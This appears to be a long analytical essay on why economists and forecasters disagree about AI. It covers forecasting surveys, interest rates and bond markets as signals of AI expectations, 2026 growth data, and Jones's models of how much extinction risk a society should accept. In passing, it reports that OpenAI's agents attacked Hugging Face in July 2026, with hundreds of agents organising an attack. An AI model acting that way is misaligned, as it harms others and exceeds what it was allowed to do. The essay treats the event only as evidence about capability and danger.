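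The tournament results fit this explanation only partly. The superforecasters halved their odds of very fast growth, so they evidently learned something in the discussion that they considered about twice as likely if such growth doesn't happen as if it does. The same update would have lowered the AI experts' probability from 25 percent to 14 percent, but their forecast didn't change. They may have already heard the sceptical arguments and allowed for them, or each group may have read the other's arguments less generously than its own.

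Clancy's essay is about growth, but starting beliefs could also affect fear of catastrophe. The sceptics in the 2023 study tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction look unlikely and would also produce a low growth forecast. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. That comparison is mainly about power, so a person could accept it and still expect AI to take 200 years.

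Profession doesn't determine these starting beliefs. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that people with similar training, employers and data often disagree widely about both timelines and risk. Language models drafted most of their RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

Improvements in AI seem to have changed forecasters' minds when argument had not. In the tournament, superforecasters expected an advanced AI system, defined partly by its ability to pass a two-hour Turing test, in 2060, and AI experts expected it in 2046. By the spring of 2026, superforecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected AGI in 2047 and the panel's experts expected it in 2050, and both groups gave it an 80 percent chance by 2100. These figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The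 definitions and the people differ, so the comparison is loose. But the panel also asked the same 264 people twice, nine months apart, to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points, about twice as much as the experts'.

### The same people in a slow world and a fast one

The best recent evidence on speed and risk comes from the same panel. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked respondents for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They answered once for slow AI progress up to 2030, which leaves AI a capable assistant, and once for rapid progress, which makes it at least a match for the best humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians:

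| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each person here answered for both worlds, so the fivefold rise in the odds by 2100 can't come from differences in temperament, friends or values, as it could in a comparison of two groups. Optimists and pessimists both said the odds rise because fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

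The two scenarios differ in how powerful AI is as well as how fast it arrives, so some of the fivefold rise may come from power. But most of these experts expect AGI before 2100 anyway. If only power mattered, and a slow start delayed it by just a decade or two, the odds in the two scenarios should move closer together later in the century. The ratio between them falls from about 12 in 2030 to 5 in 2050, but then stays at 5. The experts seem to think that the pace itself matters, or that a slow start means a very long delay.

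The panel's concern about AI risk depends on how fast capabilities advance and hardly at all on economic growth. In its February forecasts, growth is only 3 to 5 percent a year up to 2030 even in the scenario that makes a catastrophe five times as likely, so a modest growth forecast offers little reassurance. However, the risk figures pool all the experts, and the economists among them might see less danger.

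A fivefold difference is close to the 2022 gap between superforecasters and AI experts, who put the chance of the same outcome at 2.1 and 12 percent respectively. But speed could explain a gap that large only if one group were certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress. Actual disagreements about speed are much smaller. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists at the lower and upper quartiles gave rapid progress chances of 6.7 and 20 percent. If they accept the panel's odds, and moderate progress is no more dangerous than slow progress, they should put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2.5 and 3.6 percent. Those estimates differ, but not by enough to put the economists in opposing camps.

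Expecting faster AI progress also raises hopes for its benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the panel's forecasts for rapid progress include a ten-year increase in life expectancy. A progress economist who became convinced that AI was moving fast could therefore raise their estimate of the odds of catastrophe fivefold and still be more enthusiastic about AI than before.

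The American public shows a different pattern. It expects slower progress than experts do and considers a disaster less likely, but it is also less optimistic about AI's effects. The public expects AI to take until 2037 to manage software tasks that take an expert eight hours, seven years later than experts do. It puts the chance of a smaller AI disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, at 35 percent, compared with 62 percent for experts and 70 percent for superforecasters. Yet only 42 percent of the public expects AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 percent of experts and nearly 70 percent of superforecasters.

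### Which belief came first

The 2023 study shows how hard it would be to tell whether expecting rapid change from AI causes fear of catastrophe or the reverse. Its organisers chose participants for their disagreement about risk and recruited the concerned group through effective altruists, many of whom had discussed short AI timelines and extinction for years. Someone who joined that community because of one belief would probably have picked up the other from friends. The same difficulty arises in the 2022 tournament, where about 42 percent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

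Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. They think this is mostly sensible, because if people whose reasoning you trust become more worried, they have probably learned something. But it means a whole group can revise its timelines and its fears together, and a later survey wouldn't show which argument started the change. Personality could also affect beliefs about both timelines and risk. The sceptics met more deadlines and answered more email, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience.

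Expectations about the speed of AI progress are also surprisingly hard to measure. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 when machines would be better and cheaper than humans at every task. Researchers asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50 percent put it 17 years away, while those asked for the chance by fixed years put it 34 years away. The combined forecast was 2047, but it was 2116 for the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing. Measurement errors this large would make any correlation between expected speed and fear of AI look weaker than it is. Between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. These frightened researchers could appear to expect either slow or fast change,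 depending on the forecast used.

To find out whether beliefs about speed or risk change first, researchers would have to ask the same people about both several times. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could do this, and it already has forecasts of catastrophe from the weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. If its members now give higher odds of catastrophe but the same dates for AGI, the attack made them more afraid without changing their views on speed. If the dates changed too, researchers would need to ask members what they learned from the attack, because hundreds of agents organising an attack is evidence of both capability and danger.

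## What market prices and growth figures can show

Investors, unlike survey respondents, lose money if they are wrong, so their trades may be a better guide to what they really expect. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates (what lenders earn after inflation) would already be very high if investors expected AI to transform the world soon.

### Why hope and fear both raise interest rates

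People mostly save so that they can spend later. Someone who expects to be many times richer in ten years has little reason to go without today, and someone who expects humanity to be extinct has none. If enough people held either belief, there would be less money to lend, and borrowers would have to offer higher rates to get it. A standard formula in economics expresses this as

r = d + c × g + h

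Here r is the real interest rate, d is impatience, c measures how much people dislike having more to spend in some years than in others, g is growth, and h is the yearly chance of extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the paper that grew out of the essay, count h as part of impatience, which gives the same result. With d at 1 percent and c at 1:

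| What investors expect | Calculation | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no extinction risk | 1 + 2 + 0 | 3% |
| 20% growth, no extinction risk | 1 + 20 + 0 | 21% |
| 2% growth, 5% yearly chance of extinction | 1 + 2 + 5 | 8% |
| 7% growth, no extinction risk | 1 + 7 + 0 | 8% |

The last two rows give the same rate, although one describes a frightened investor and the other a hopeful one, so a high rate alone wouldn't show which belief investors held. A low rate is more informative because it counts against both beliefs.

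The argument does not depend heavily on the exact value of c. Economists' estimates range from about 0.5 to 5, and even at 0.5, growth of 20 percent gives a real interest rate of 11 percent, while real rates in the essay's data never went above 5 percent.

Investors' uncertainty matters much more. Suppose they see a one in ten chance that growth will be 20 percent a year for the next decade, and otherwise expect 2 percent. Their expected growth rate is 3.8 percent, which suggests an interest rate of 4.8 percent. But a bond's payout is worth little to people who have become rich, so investors value the bond mainly for what it pays them if growth is 2 percent. The ten-year rate is therefore only about 3.9 percent.

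Ordinary levels of worry about AI risk would also hardly show in interest rates. A 5 percent yearly chance of extinction leaves humanity a 21 percent chance of surviving 30 years, which is bleaker than almost any forecast in the surveys. The concerned group in the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues gave a 20 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. Spread evenly, that risk is about 0.3 percent a year and would add about 0.3 percentage points to the interest rate. If people expect a disaster that some will survive, they may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates.

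### How good the evidence is

Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The periods overlap heavily, so there are fewer independent cases than the charts appear to show. None of the periods includes growth anywhere near 20 percent.

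The evidence on how extinction risk affects saving and education is indirect and comes from how people respond to their own chances of dying. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The risk of extinction might discourage saving even more, since no children would be left to inherit the money.

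At the end of 2022, the American 30-year real rate was 1.6 percent. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. They considered the first explanation reasonable, and thought prices were clearly inconsistent with the idea that such AI would arrive within ten years.

The best objection is that AI could create new products worth saving for. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that "economic growth" isn't one thing. The economist Phil Trammell points out that a rich member of Genghis Khan's horde could do little with extra money except buy another horse. If AI will soon offer longer lives, people have a reason to save for them even if they expect to be rich. Basil Halperin considers this one of the two or three best arguments against his thesis, but he expects people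 to be rich enough to afford the new goods anyway (Future of Life Institute Podcast's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*). If Trammell is right, the prospect of AI-driven growth would no longer raise interest rates but fear of extinction still would, so a low rate would be weak evidence about expected growth.

Share prices are harder to interpret because faster growth can raise both future profits and the interest rate used to value them. At an interest rate of 3 percent, $100 of profit ten years from now is worth $74 today, and at 21 percent it is worth $15. If profits kept pace with the economy, ten years of 20 percent growth would make them about five times as large as ten years of 2 percent growth would. The two effects would roughly cancel out, though an individual chipmaker could still do very well.

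### Cowen's challenge to the worried

Cowen presented the interest-rate argument in Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023) and has since cited calm market prices as a reason to doubt a rapid transformation. The argument conflicts with what Chow and colleagues call Cowen's Third Law, that "all propositions about real interest rates are wrong".

The journalist Tom Chivers had written that betting against the market would be a terrible idea because he expected AI to boost the economy enormously, and that such a bet would be pointless if AI killed everyone. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), Cowen answered that Chivers could keep his shares and also buy puts far out of the money, which give the right to sell at a fixed price and pay off only if the market crashes. Cowen suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them. He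 argued that most of the bad scenarios include a stage of great alarm before everyone dies, when the owner could sell the puts at a profit. He suspects that people worried about AI don't buy them because, deep down, they don't think it will be that bad.

Buying puts is a less attractive bet than he suggests. The experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel put the chance of a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 5 percent if AI progresses rapidly, or about 0.2 percent a year. If the puts paid off only in such a disaster, and there was always time to sell them, a year's worth would have to return nearly 500 times their price to break even. Puts would also pay off in milder crashes, but then they would mostly be a bet on those crashes, and they would pay best in the futures that worry people least. If Yudkowsky is right that there will be no period of alarm before the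 disaster, they would pay nothing.

Cowen's challenge is stronger against someone who thinks catastrophe is likely within ten years and expects plenty of warning, because that person has a reason to buy insurance, or at least to explain why they haven't.

Yglesias replied in September that the investment advice he gets from people worried about AI safety is mostly bullish. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off. They also told him to work for Anthropic for the stock, which he didn't do but which would have paid off too. For an ordinary investor, these advisers' belief that AI will be transformative matters more than their fear of extinction. So the worried and the very hopeful make the same bet, against people who think AI is a bubble.

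Suppose an investor thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and will otherwise triple share prices. Shares then triple in every future where the investor is alive to spend the money. Raising the chance of extinction to 50 percent makes saving less worthwhile, but it doesn't make a bet against shares any better.

Cowen had dismissed such purchases as easy bets, because someone who is wrong about AI still earns a normal return on shares. This is fair about Nvidia shares or an index fund, but some of the people Yglesias knows recommend call options on index funds, which pay only if the market rises a lot and otherwise expire worthless. People who buy those options risk losing money if AI disappoints, though they are betting on how fast AI advances, not on how dangerous it is. Yglesias admits it is a little embarrassing for people worried about AI that their investments look so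 much like the optimists'.

Puts have the opposite problem, because investors may do roughly what Cowen recommends only out of fear for their profits. The Jerusalem Post's *AI investors hedge against losses amid tech stock selloff* describes investors buying puts to protect their gains as AI shares fell and borrowing costs rose.

### Why prices might be wrong for years

A bet on the distant future ties up money for a long time. Halperin compares it to prediction markets on American presidential elections, where people with no chance of winning can have surprisingly good odds four years ahead. Anyone who bet against them would have to leave the money there until the election. An investor who borrows to bet on higher interest rates also faces the risk that a temporary fall in rates can wipe out the investment before the prediction comes true.

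People who expect fast AI progress have also had more profitable options than betting against bonds. If the real yield on a new ten-year bond rises from 2.65 to 5 percent, the bond loses about 18 percent of its value, and someone who bet against it without borrowed money gains roughly that much. Nvidia's shares rose by about 1,000 percent between the essay's publication and Halperin's interview. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose arguments with Halperin inspired the essay, expects interest rates to rise as bond traders start to take AI seriously, and he started a hedge fund to invest in AI. The fund had about $1.5 billion at the time of the interview, which is tiny compared with the market for American government debt.

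Prices reflect the views of the people whose trades set them, who may be better informed than average. But prices can't reflect information that no trader has. Halperin accepts that if ten people built a superhuman AI in a basement and told nobody, interest rates would not reflect it.

A person who bets on human extinction can't collect if they win, so the usual remedy is for the optimist to pay first. The worried person might receive $1,000 now and owe $2,000 in ten years if humanity survives, which amounts to a loan at about 7 percent a year. But the optimist will want proof that the $2,000 will be there, and a worried person who keeps that sum in the bank as proof gets little use out of having the $1,000 early. Bets on interest rates have a milder form of the same problem. If rates soar because everyone expects to die, the winner's money will have little use in the short time left.

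### Interest rates and growth in 2026

Real interest rates have risen a good deal since the essay. On 17 September 2026 the US Treasury sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.653 percent, the highest at such a sale since 2008, according to 金融界's *美国10年期TIPS中标实际收益率创2008年以来新高* (2026), a machine-written report on a Chinese financial site. Under the formula, with d and c at 1, that yield is consistent with growth of about 1.65 percent and no risk of extinction.

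Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, finds that most of the rise in ten-year rates since February was in real rates, so higher expected inflation doesn't explain most of it. The many other possible causes include a conflict with Iran and the Federal Reserve's first rate increase since 2023. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, points to heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies. 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, more than twice their total for all of 2025.

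AI has probably helped to raise interest rates by making companies want to borrow more, which pushes up rates even if savers expect nothing unusual. Chow and colleagues described a different mechanism, in which people save less because they expect either to become rich or to die. The companies seeking loans evidently expect AI to be very profitable, but AI can be very profitable without making the economy grow by 20 percent a year.

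American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The economy actually grew by about 1.1 percent in those three months, and 4.3 percent is what a full year at that pace would bring. The average since 1947 is 3.1 percent, as Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) notes. (The familiar figure of 2 percent is closer to growth per person.)

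One quarter of strong growth is little evidence that AI is speeding up the economy, because quarterly growth varies widely and the estimates are revised. U.S. growth was 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the fourth (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The bureau first estimated growth in the latest quarter at 3.4 percent, then raised the estimate to 4.3 percent. That revision was nearly twice the half point that Cowen expects AI to add to annual growth.

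Building data centres also adds to output, before any AI runs in them. Econbrowser finds that AI investment made a large contribution to growth, but a more modest one after subtracting imported equipment. Yglesias warns against assuming that America would have lost the remaining growth without AI, because the workers and materials would have been used for something else.

Productivity is closer to what the forecasts predict. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour in nonfarm business rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, but the rate in manufacturing was only 0.3 percent. Over the year to the third quarter, nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, well below the roughly 3 percent of the computer boom.

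These figures rule out an explosion that has already begun. They can't show whether AI has added half a percentage point to growth or nothing, and won't be able to for a long time. If growth in a typical year differs from its average by 2 points, even a ten-year average can easily be off by 0.6 points. The figures also don't measure how capable AI has become.

### What the forecasts imply for 2030

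Growth of 15 percent would be visible within a year, whereas growth of 3 percent in 2030 would fit nearly everyone's expectations.

| View | Growth in 2030 | If growth turns out to be 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Cowen | About 2.5% | As expected |
| Moll and Imas | Up to 4–5%, their baseline for the next 10 to 15 years | Slow, but growth could pick up later |
| Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario | 15.4% | The scenario didn't happen |
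| Erdil and Besiroglu | Not yet explosive | No surprise, since they expect AI to do all remote work only in the 2040s |
| Yudkowsky | Ordinary, if anyone is alive | No comfort |

Bond prices can test forecasts about later dates before those dates arrive. Erdil forecasts that the economy will double every year from about 2045. With d and c at 1 and growth of 2.5 percent until then, an investor who was sure of this would demand about 28 percent a year on a 30-year bond. The actual real yield in August 2026 was a little over 3 percent, so bond investors clearly aren't sure of it. But investors who gave his forecast a one in ten chance would demand only about a third of a percentage point more than investors who ruled it out, and the deficit or the war could raise yields by that much.

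## Whether values divide the two sides

Suppose two economists agree that AI will make the economy grow by 10 percent a year and that it has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, but one wants to go ahead with developing it and the other wants to stop. They can't settle their argument with bond prices and growth figures, because they already agree on the forecasts.

The two sides may disagree about morality, for example about whether people who aren't born yet count as much as people alive today. Or they may share a morality but differ in their attitude to risk, so that one would stake a comfortable life on the chance of a much richer one and the other wouldn't. Both are differences in values in the ordinary sense. But a person who distrusts long arguments about the future may reject the 5 percent figure itself, which is a disagreement about standards of evidence rather than values.

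### A tenfold gain or death

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. He measures how well off someone is by a number economists call utility, and sets the utility of being dead at zero. He values a life at about $10 million, a figure common in American policy. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 a year, roughly six times the $40,000 or so that the average American consumes annually.

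Now imagine a gamble that makes everyone ten times as rich or kills them all. If consumption today is 1 and life today is worth 6 units of utility, two common formulas for the utility of consumption *c* are

logarithmic: u = 6 + ln(*c*)

levelling off: u = 7 − 1/*c*

Under the first formula, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and a tenfold rise in consumption increases utility from 6 to 8.3. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival times 8.3 exceeds 6, so the largest acceptable chance of death is about 28 percent. Under the second formula, a tenfold rise increases utility only to 6.9, and the limit is about 13 percent. The formulas differ in what economists call relative risk aversion, which is 1 in the first and 2 in the second. The higher it is, the faster the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

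| Consumption if the gamble succeeds | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Ten times | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| A hundred times | 43% | 14% | 8% |
| Infinite | anything short of certain death | 14% | 8% |

The three attitudes give similar answers for a small gain but very different ones for an enormous gain. Jones finds the bottom left cell of the table unappealing, and much of macroeconomics assumes risk aversion above 1.

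Differences in income can also lead people to disagree about the gamble. With risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a 26 percent chance of death for a tenfold gain, and someone who consumes twice as much should accept only 6 percent. Jones therefore expects people in poor countries to be more willing to gamble. But few writers who argue about AI are poor, so income probably explains little of the split among them.

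### How long to keep going

In Jones's first model, a society can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Jones calls his figures for the danger "completely made up". If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, the risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption. That is less than the 10 percent gain, so it makes sense to start. As people get richer, each year of life becomes more valuable to them, and they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

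With logarithmic utility, people stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total chance of extinction has reached one in three. With risk aversion of 2, they stop after four and a half years, 57 percent richer, having run a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the estimated danger doubles to 2 percent a year, however, the first year's risk is equivalent to a 12 percent loss, which exceeds the 10 percent gain, so nobody should start under either formula and the difference in values no longer affects the decision.

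In this model, the speed of growth alone does not change the stopping point, which depends only on the ratio of growth to danger. If AI brought growth of 20 percent a year with a 2 percent yearly risk, people would get just as rich and run the same total risk as they would at half those rates, but in half the time. A higher growth forecast is a reason for caution only if the danger rises faster than growth does. Jones thinks faster growth and greater danger go together, because an AI able to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten human existence.

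### A larger prize and a larger danger

In Jones's second model, people choose once whether to adopt AI. If they don't, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. If they do, either everyone dies at once or consumption grows faster than that forever. In both cases, 1 percent of people die each year from ordinary causes, and people discount the future by another 1 percent a year. With risk aversion of 2, they should accept up to a 4.9 percent risk of extinction for growth of 10 percent a year. This limit is lower than in the tenfold gamble because people would get richer even without AI and the extra gains take time to arrive.

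The same equations give the acceptable risk for other rates of growth:

| Growth with AI | Logarithmic utility | Risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 18% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 36% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 56% | 5.9% |
| 30% | 67% | 6.3% |

Differences in values may not show in people's opinions about AI until they expect it to bring fast growth. Suppose two people agree that AI bringing growth of 2.5 percent carries a 0.5 percent risk of extinction, and that AI bringing 20 percent carries a 10 percent risk. One has logarithmic utility and the other has risk aversion of 2. If they expect slow growth, both want to go ahead. If they expect fast growth, the person with logarithmic utility still wants to go ahead, but the other wants to stop.

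This also makes it hard to predict how an economist would respond to a changed forecast. One with logarithmic utility who moved from the first row to the fourth could become 20 times as afraid of AI and still want it more than before.

Hardly anyone in the dispute proposes giving up AI for ever, but Jones's model leaves out the option of waiting until it is safer. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, adds that option, and a correction to its code makes a pause the best choice in some cases. Under Jones's equations, whether waiting is worthwhile depends heavily on attitudes to risk. For an AI that would bring 10 percent growth at a 4 percent risk, a ten-year wait is worthwhile with risk aversion of 2 if it brings the risk below 2.9 percent. With logarithmic utility, the wait isn't worthwhile even if it removes the risk completely.

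### Longer lives and later generations

If AI also halved the yearly death rate, a person with risk aversion of 2 should accept up to a 29 percent risk of extinction for 10 percent growth. Without the lower death rate, the limit is 4.9 percent, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7 percent. Extra wealth matters less and less to people who are already rich, but extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way. A cautious person's willingness to accept risk from AI therefore depends much more on what AI does for medicine than on whether growth is 10 percent or 30. The medical gains are a forecast, and anyone who shares Cowen's doubts about how fast the FDA can approve drugs should accept less risk.

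Caring more about distant generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk from AI. If AI brings infinite consumption, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk in Jones's model from 7 to 3 percent, and not discounting it at all lowers it to zero. But if AI also halves the death rate, discounting less raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. The model holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. With almost no discounting, this makes the future with AI worth about eleven times as much as the future without it.

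I would be a mistake to read the 91 percent as a finding about what longtermists should accept.

 

Jones assumes that lifespans never increase without AI, and that a society that rejects AI can never adopt it later. A longtermist would answer that a civilisation that survives has plenty of time to find the same cures more safely. Jones also gives a simpler example with a fixed number of births, in which doubling everyone's lifespan justifies an existential risk of up to 50 percent.

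All these figures depend on one moral assumption. Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He notes that many people feel extinction is worse, and they would set lower limits on acceptable risk.

### What a selfish society would spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), his next paper on the subject, Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent and led the United States to give up about 4 percent of GDP. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

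Jones's model assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction about ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The model also sets risk aversion at 2 and assumes people give no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, or about $13,000 per American per year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

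| Change to the assumptions | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| People also value one future generation, as large as today's population | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. The guess about what such spending can achieve is the weakest part of the calculation, since nobody has tried spending this much on AI safety.

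The results weaken the idea that concern about AI requires unusual morals. Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, where they argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They also argue that a democracy could not use the longtermist argument, because it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

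People with identical values can favour opposite policies if they estimate the risk differently. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, the optimal spending on reducing AI risk falls to zero once the risk over the decade is below about a quarter of a percent. The sceptics in the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12 percent for the whole period to 2100, so they should spend nothing. The concerned group's estimate of 20 percent is equivalent to nearly 3 percent a decade, which would justify spending more than 23 percent of GDP. Adding a future generation to the calculation wouldn't change the sceptics' answer.

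Jones expects weak links to hold back growth for decades, yet he thinks society very likely spends too little on reducing AI risk. He now works for Anthropic, which has an interest in the question. According to the disclosure in Huxiu's Chinese translation of his 2026 journal article, the company approached him when the article was already in proof, and he became a paid employee on 30 June 2026. He had published his models of extinction risk well before that, so the job can't explain them, but it is a reason to read his later work more carefully. Anthropic predicts far more dramatic AI progress within two years, which Jones could accept without changing his growth forecast.

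### Cowen's seven hundred years

In the Mercatus Center's *Tyler Cowen on Maximizing Growth and Thinking for the Future*, Cowen's case for growth starts from the principle that the welfare of future generations counts for just as much as that of the present one. His guess about how long civilisation will last therefore doesn't imply a lack of interest in the distant future.

He explained the guess in *The Great Reset*, a 2020 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, where he put it at another 700 or 800 years. He reasoned that a major war is unlikely in any one year but will come over enough years, and he asked what would happen when a nuclear weapon costs $50,000. He thought civilisation as we know it might not survive, though not every human would necessarily die.

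A short horizon favours growth over safety, as Max Daniel explained in 2021. If civilisation has 700 years left, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves seven years on average. If it has a million years left, the same cut saves 10,000. Cowen said that with too long a horizon, people care only about safety and no longer about growth.

He mostly treats the horizon as a forecast rather than a value, since he lets evidence affect how confident he is in it. He defends it with evidence about wars, and when the psychologist Steven Pinker couldn't answer his question about cheap nuclear weapons, he took this as a reason to be more confident. The exception is his doubt that people will settle other planets. It rests partly on the speed of light, but he also dislikes the implication that the world we live in would hardly matter beside the galaxies. That intuition about which arguments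 should guide us comes close to a value.

If civilisation lasts another 700 years on average, as Cowen expects, and the danger is spread evenly, the chance that it ends in any given century is 13 percent. Cowen said a major war was probably not close, so he may put most of the danger later. But he also told Patel that destroying things costs much less than building them, and that a "wacky general" or a mistake was a more likely cause of disaster than a hostile empire. AI that makes weapons easier to design would increase this danger, so his reasons for expecting a short future are better reasons to worry about AI than he seems to allow.

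The horizon also depends on whether people can reduce the danger. If they could make war or AI much safer, civilisation might last far longer than 700 years, and that safety work would be worth correspondingly more. Aschenbrenner, in *Benjamin Yeoh Interviews Me (Podcast)*, says Cowen gets the lifespan of civilisation wrong. A longer horizon could still favour faster growth. Aschenbrenner and Phil Trammell have suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but too poor to spend enough on safety. If so, faster growth could get it through the dangerous period sooner.

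### Crawford and Collier

Jason Crawford and Clara Collier, who like each other's movements, showed such differences in a June 2024 exchange. Crawford admits he is oversimplifying when he says that effective altruists worry about what could go wrong with a new technology, while progress people are excited about what could go right. He suspects this is a matter of temperament that argument can hardly change.

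They also hold different moral theories. Collier calls herself an altruist and close enough to a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the total well-being they produce. Crawford believes in enlightened egoism and is neither an altruist nor a utilitarian. In his view, each person has their own good, and people benefit from cooperating because they have so much in common. He wants to live in a world of progress and wants the same for everyone he cares about.

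This contrast explains less of the split than one might expect. Collier isn't a longtermist. Like Crawford, she doubts that anyone can steer the world a million years from now, and she worries about technology that could arrive within decades. Even an egoist has reason to avoid being killed by it, and in Jones's model a selfish society spends a sixth of its income on avoiding that.

Their disagreement about evidence matters more. Crawford says progress people tend to refuse to put a probability on an AI catastrophe because there are too many unknown unknowns. Collier agrees that such numbers can give a false sense of rigour and often mix up quite different outcomes, but she doesn't accept that the question is unanswerable. She says most arguments about AI risk concern how existing technology will perform over the next few years or decades. Anyone who thinks nothing can be said about that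 would also have to consider a singularity and centuries of business as usual equally unpredictable.

Collier is right that refusing to name a number doesn't avoid the gamble. In Jones's second model, a person with risk aversion of 2 who supports AI that brings 10 percent growth is acting as if the risk were below 4.9 percent. Crawford could reply that he doesn't make decisions by multiplying made-up probabilities by made-up utilities, and Jones doesn't claim his figures are more than illustrations.

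Cowen's standard is to trust the experts in each field. He told Patel in 2024 that he believes AI researchers about how strong AI will become, and people who study the spread of technology about how slowly the world will adopt it. This standard gives a clear answer about growth but not about extinction, because it isn't obvious who the experts on extinction are. If they are AI researchers, Cowen would have to take the risk much more seriously than he does, because a large share of those surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave at least a 10 percent chance of something as bad as extinction.

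Crawford points to history as evidence that progress is fragile. Most inventive periods died out, and the Industrial Revolution was the first that kept going. He also worries about public hostility, citing the San Francisco crowd that set fire to a driverless Waymo car. Collier thinks the choice between fragile and unstoppable leaves out the possibility of steering progress by developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Crawford agrees in principle but says that hardly anyone explains which technologies those are, and that without such detail the idea turns into calls for a pause.

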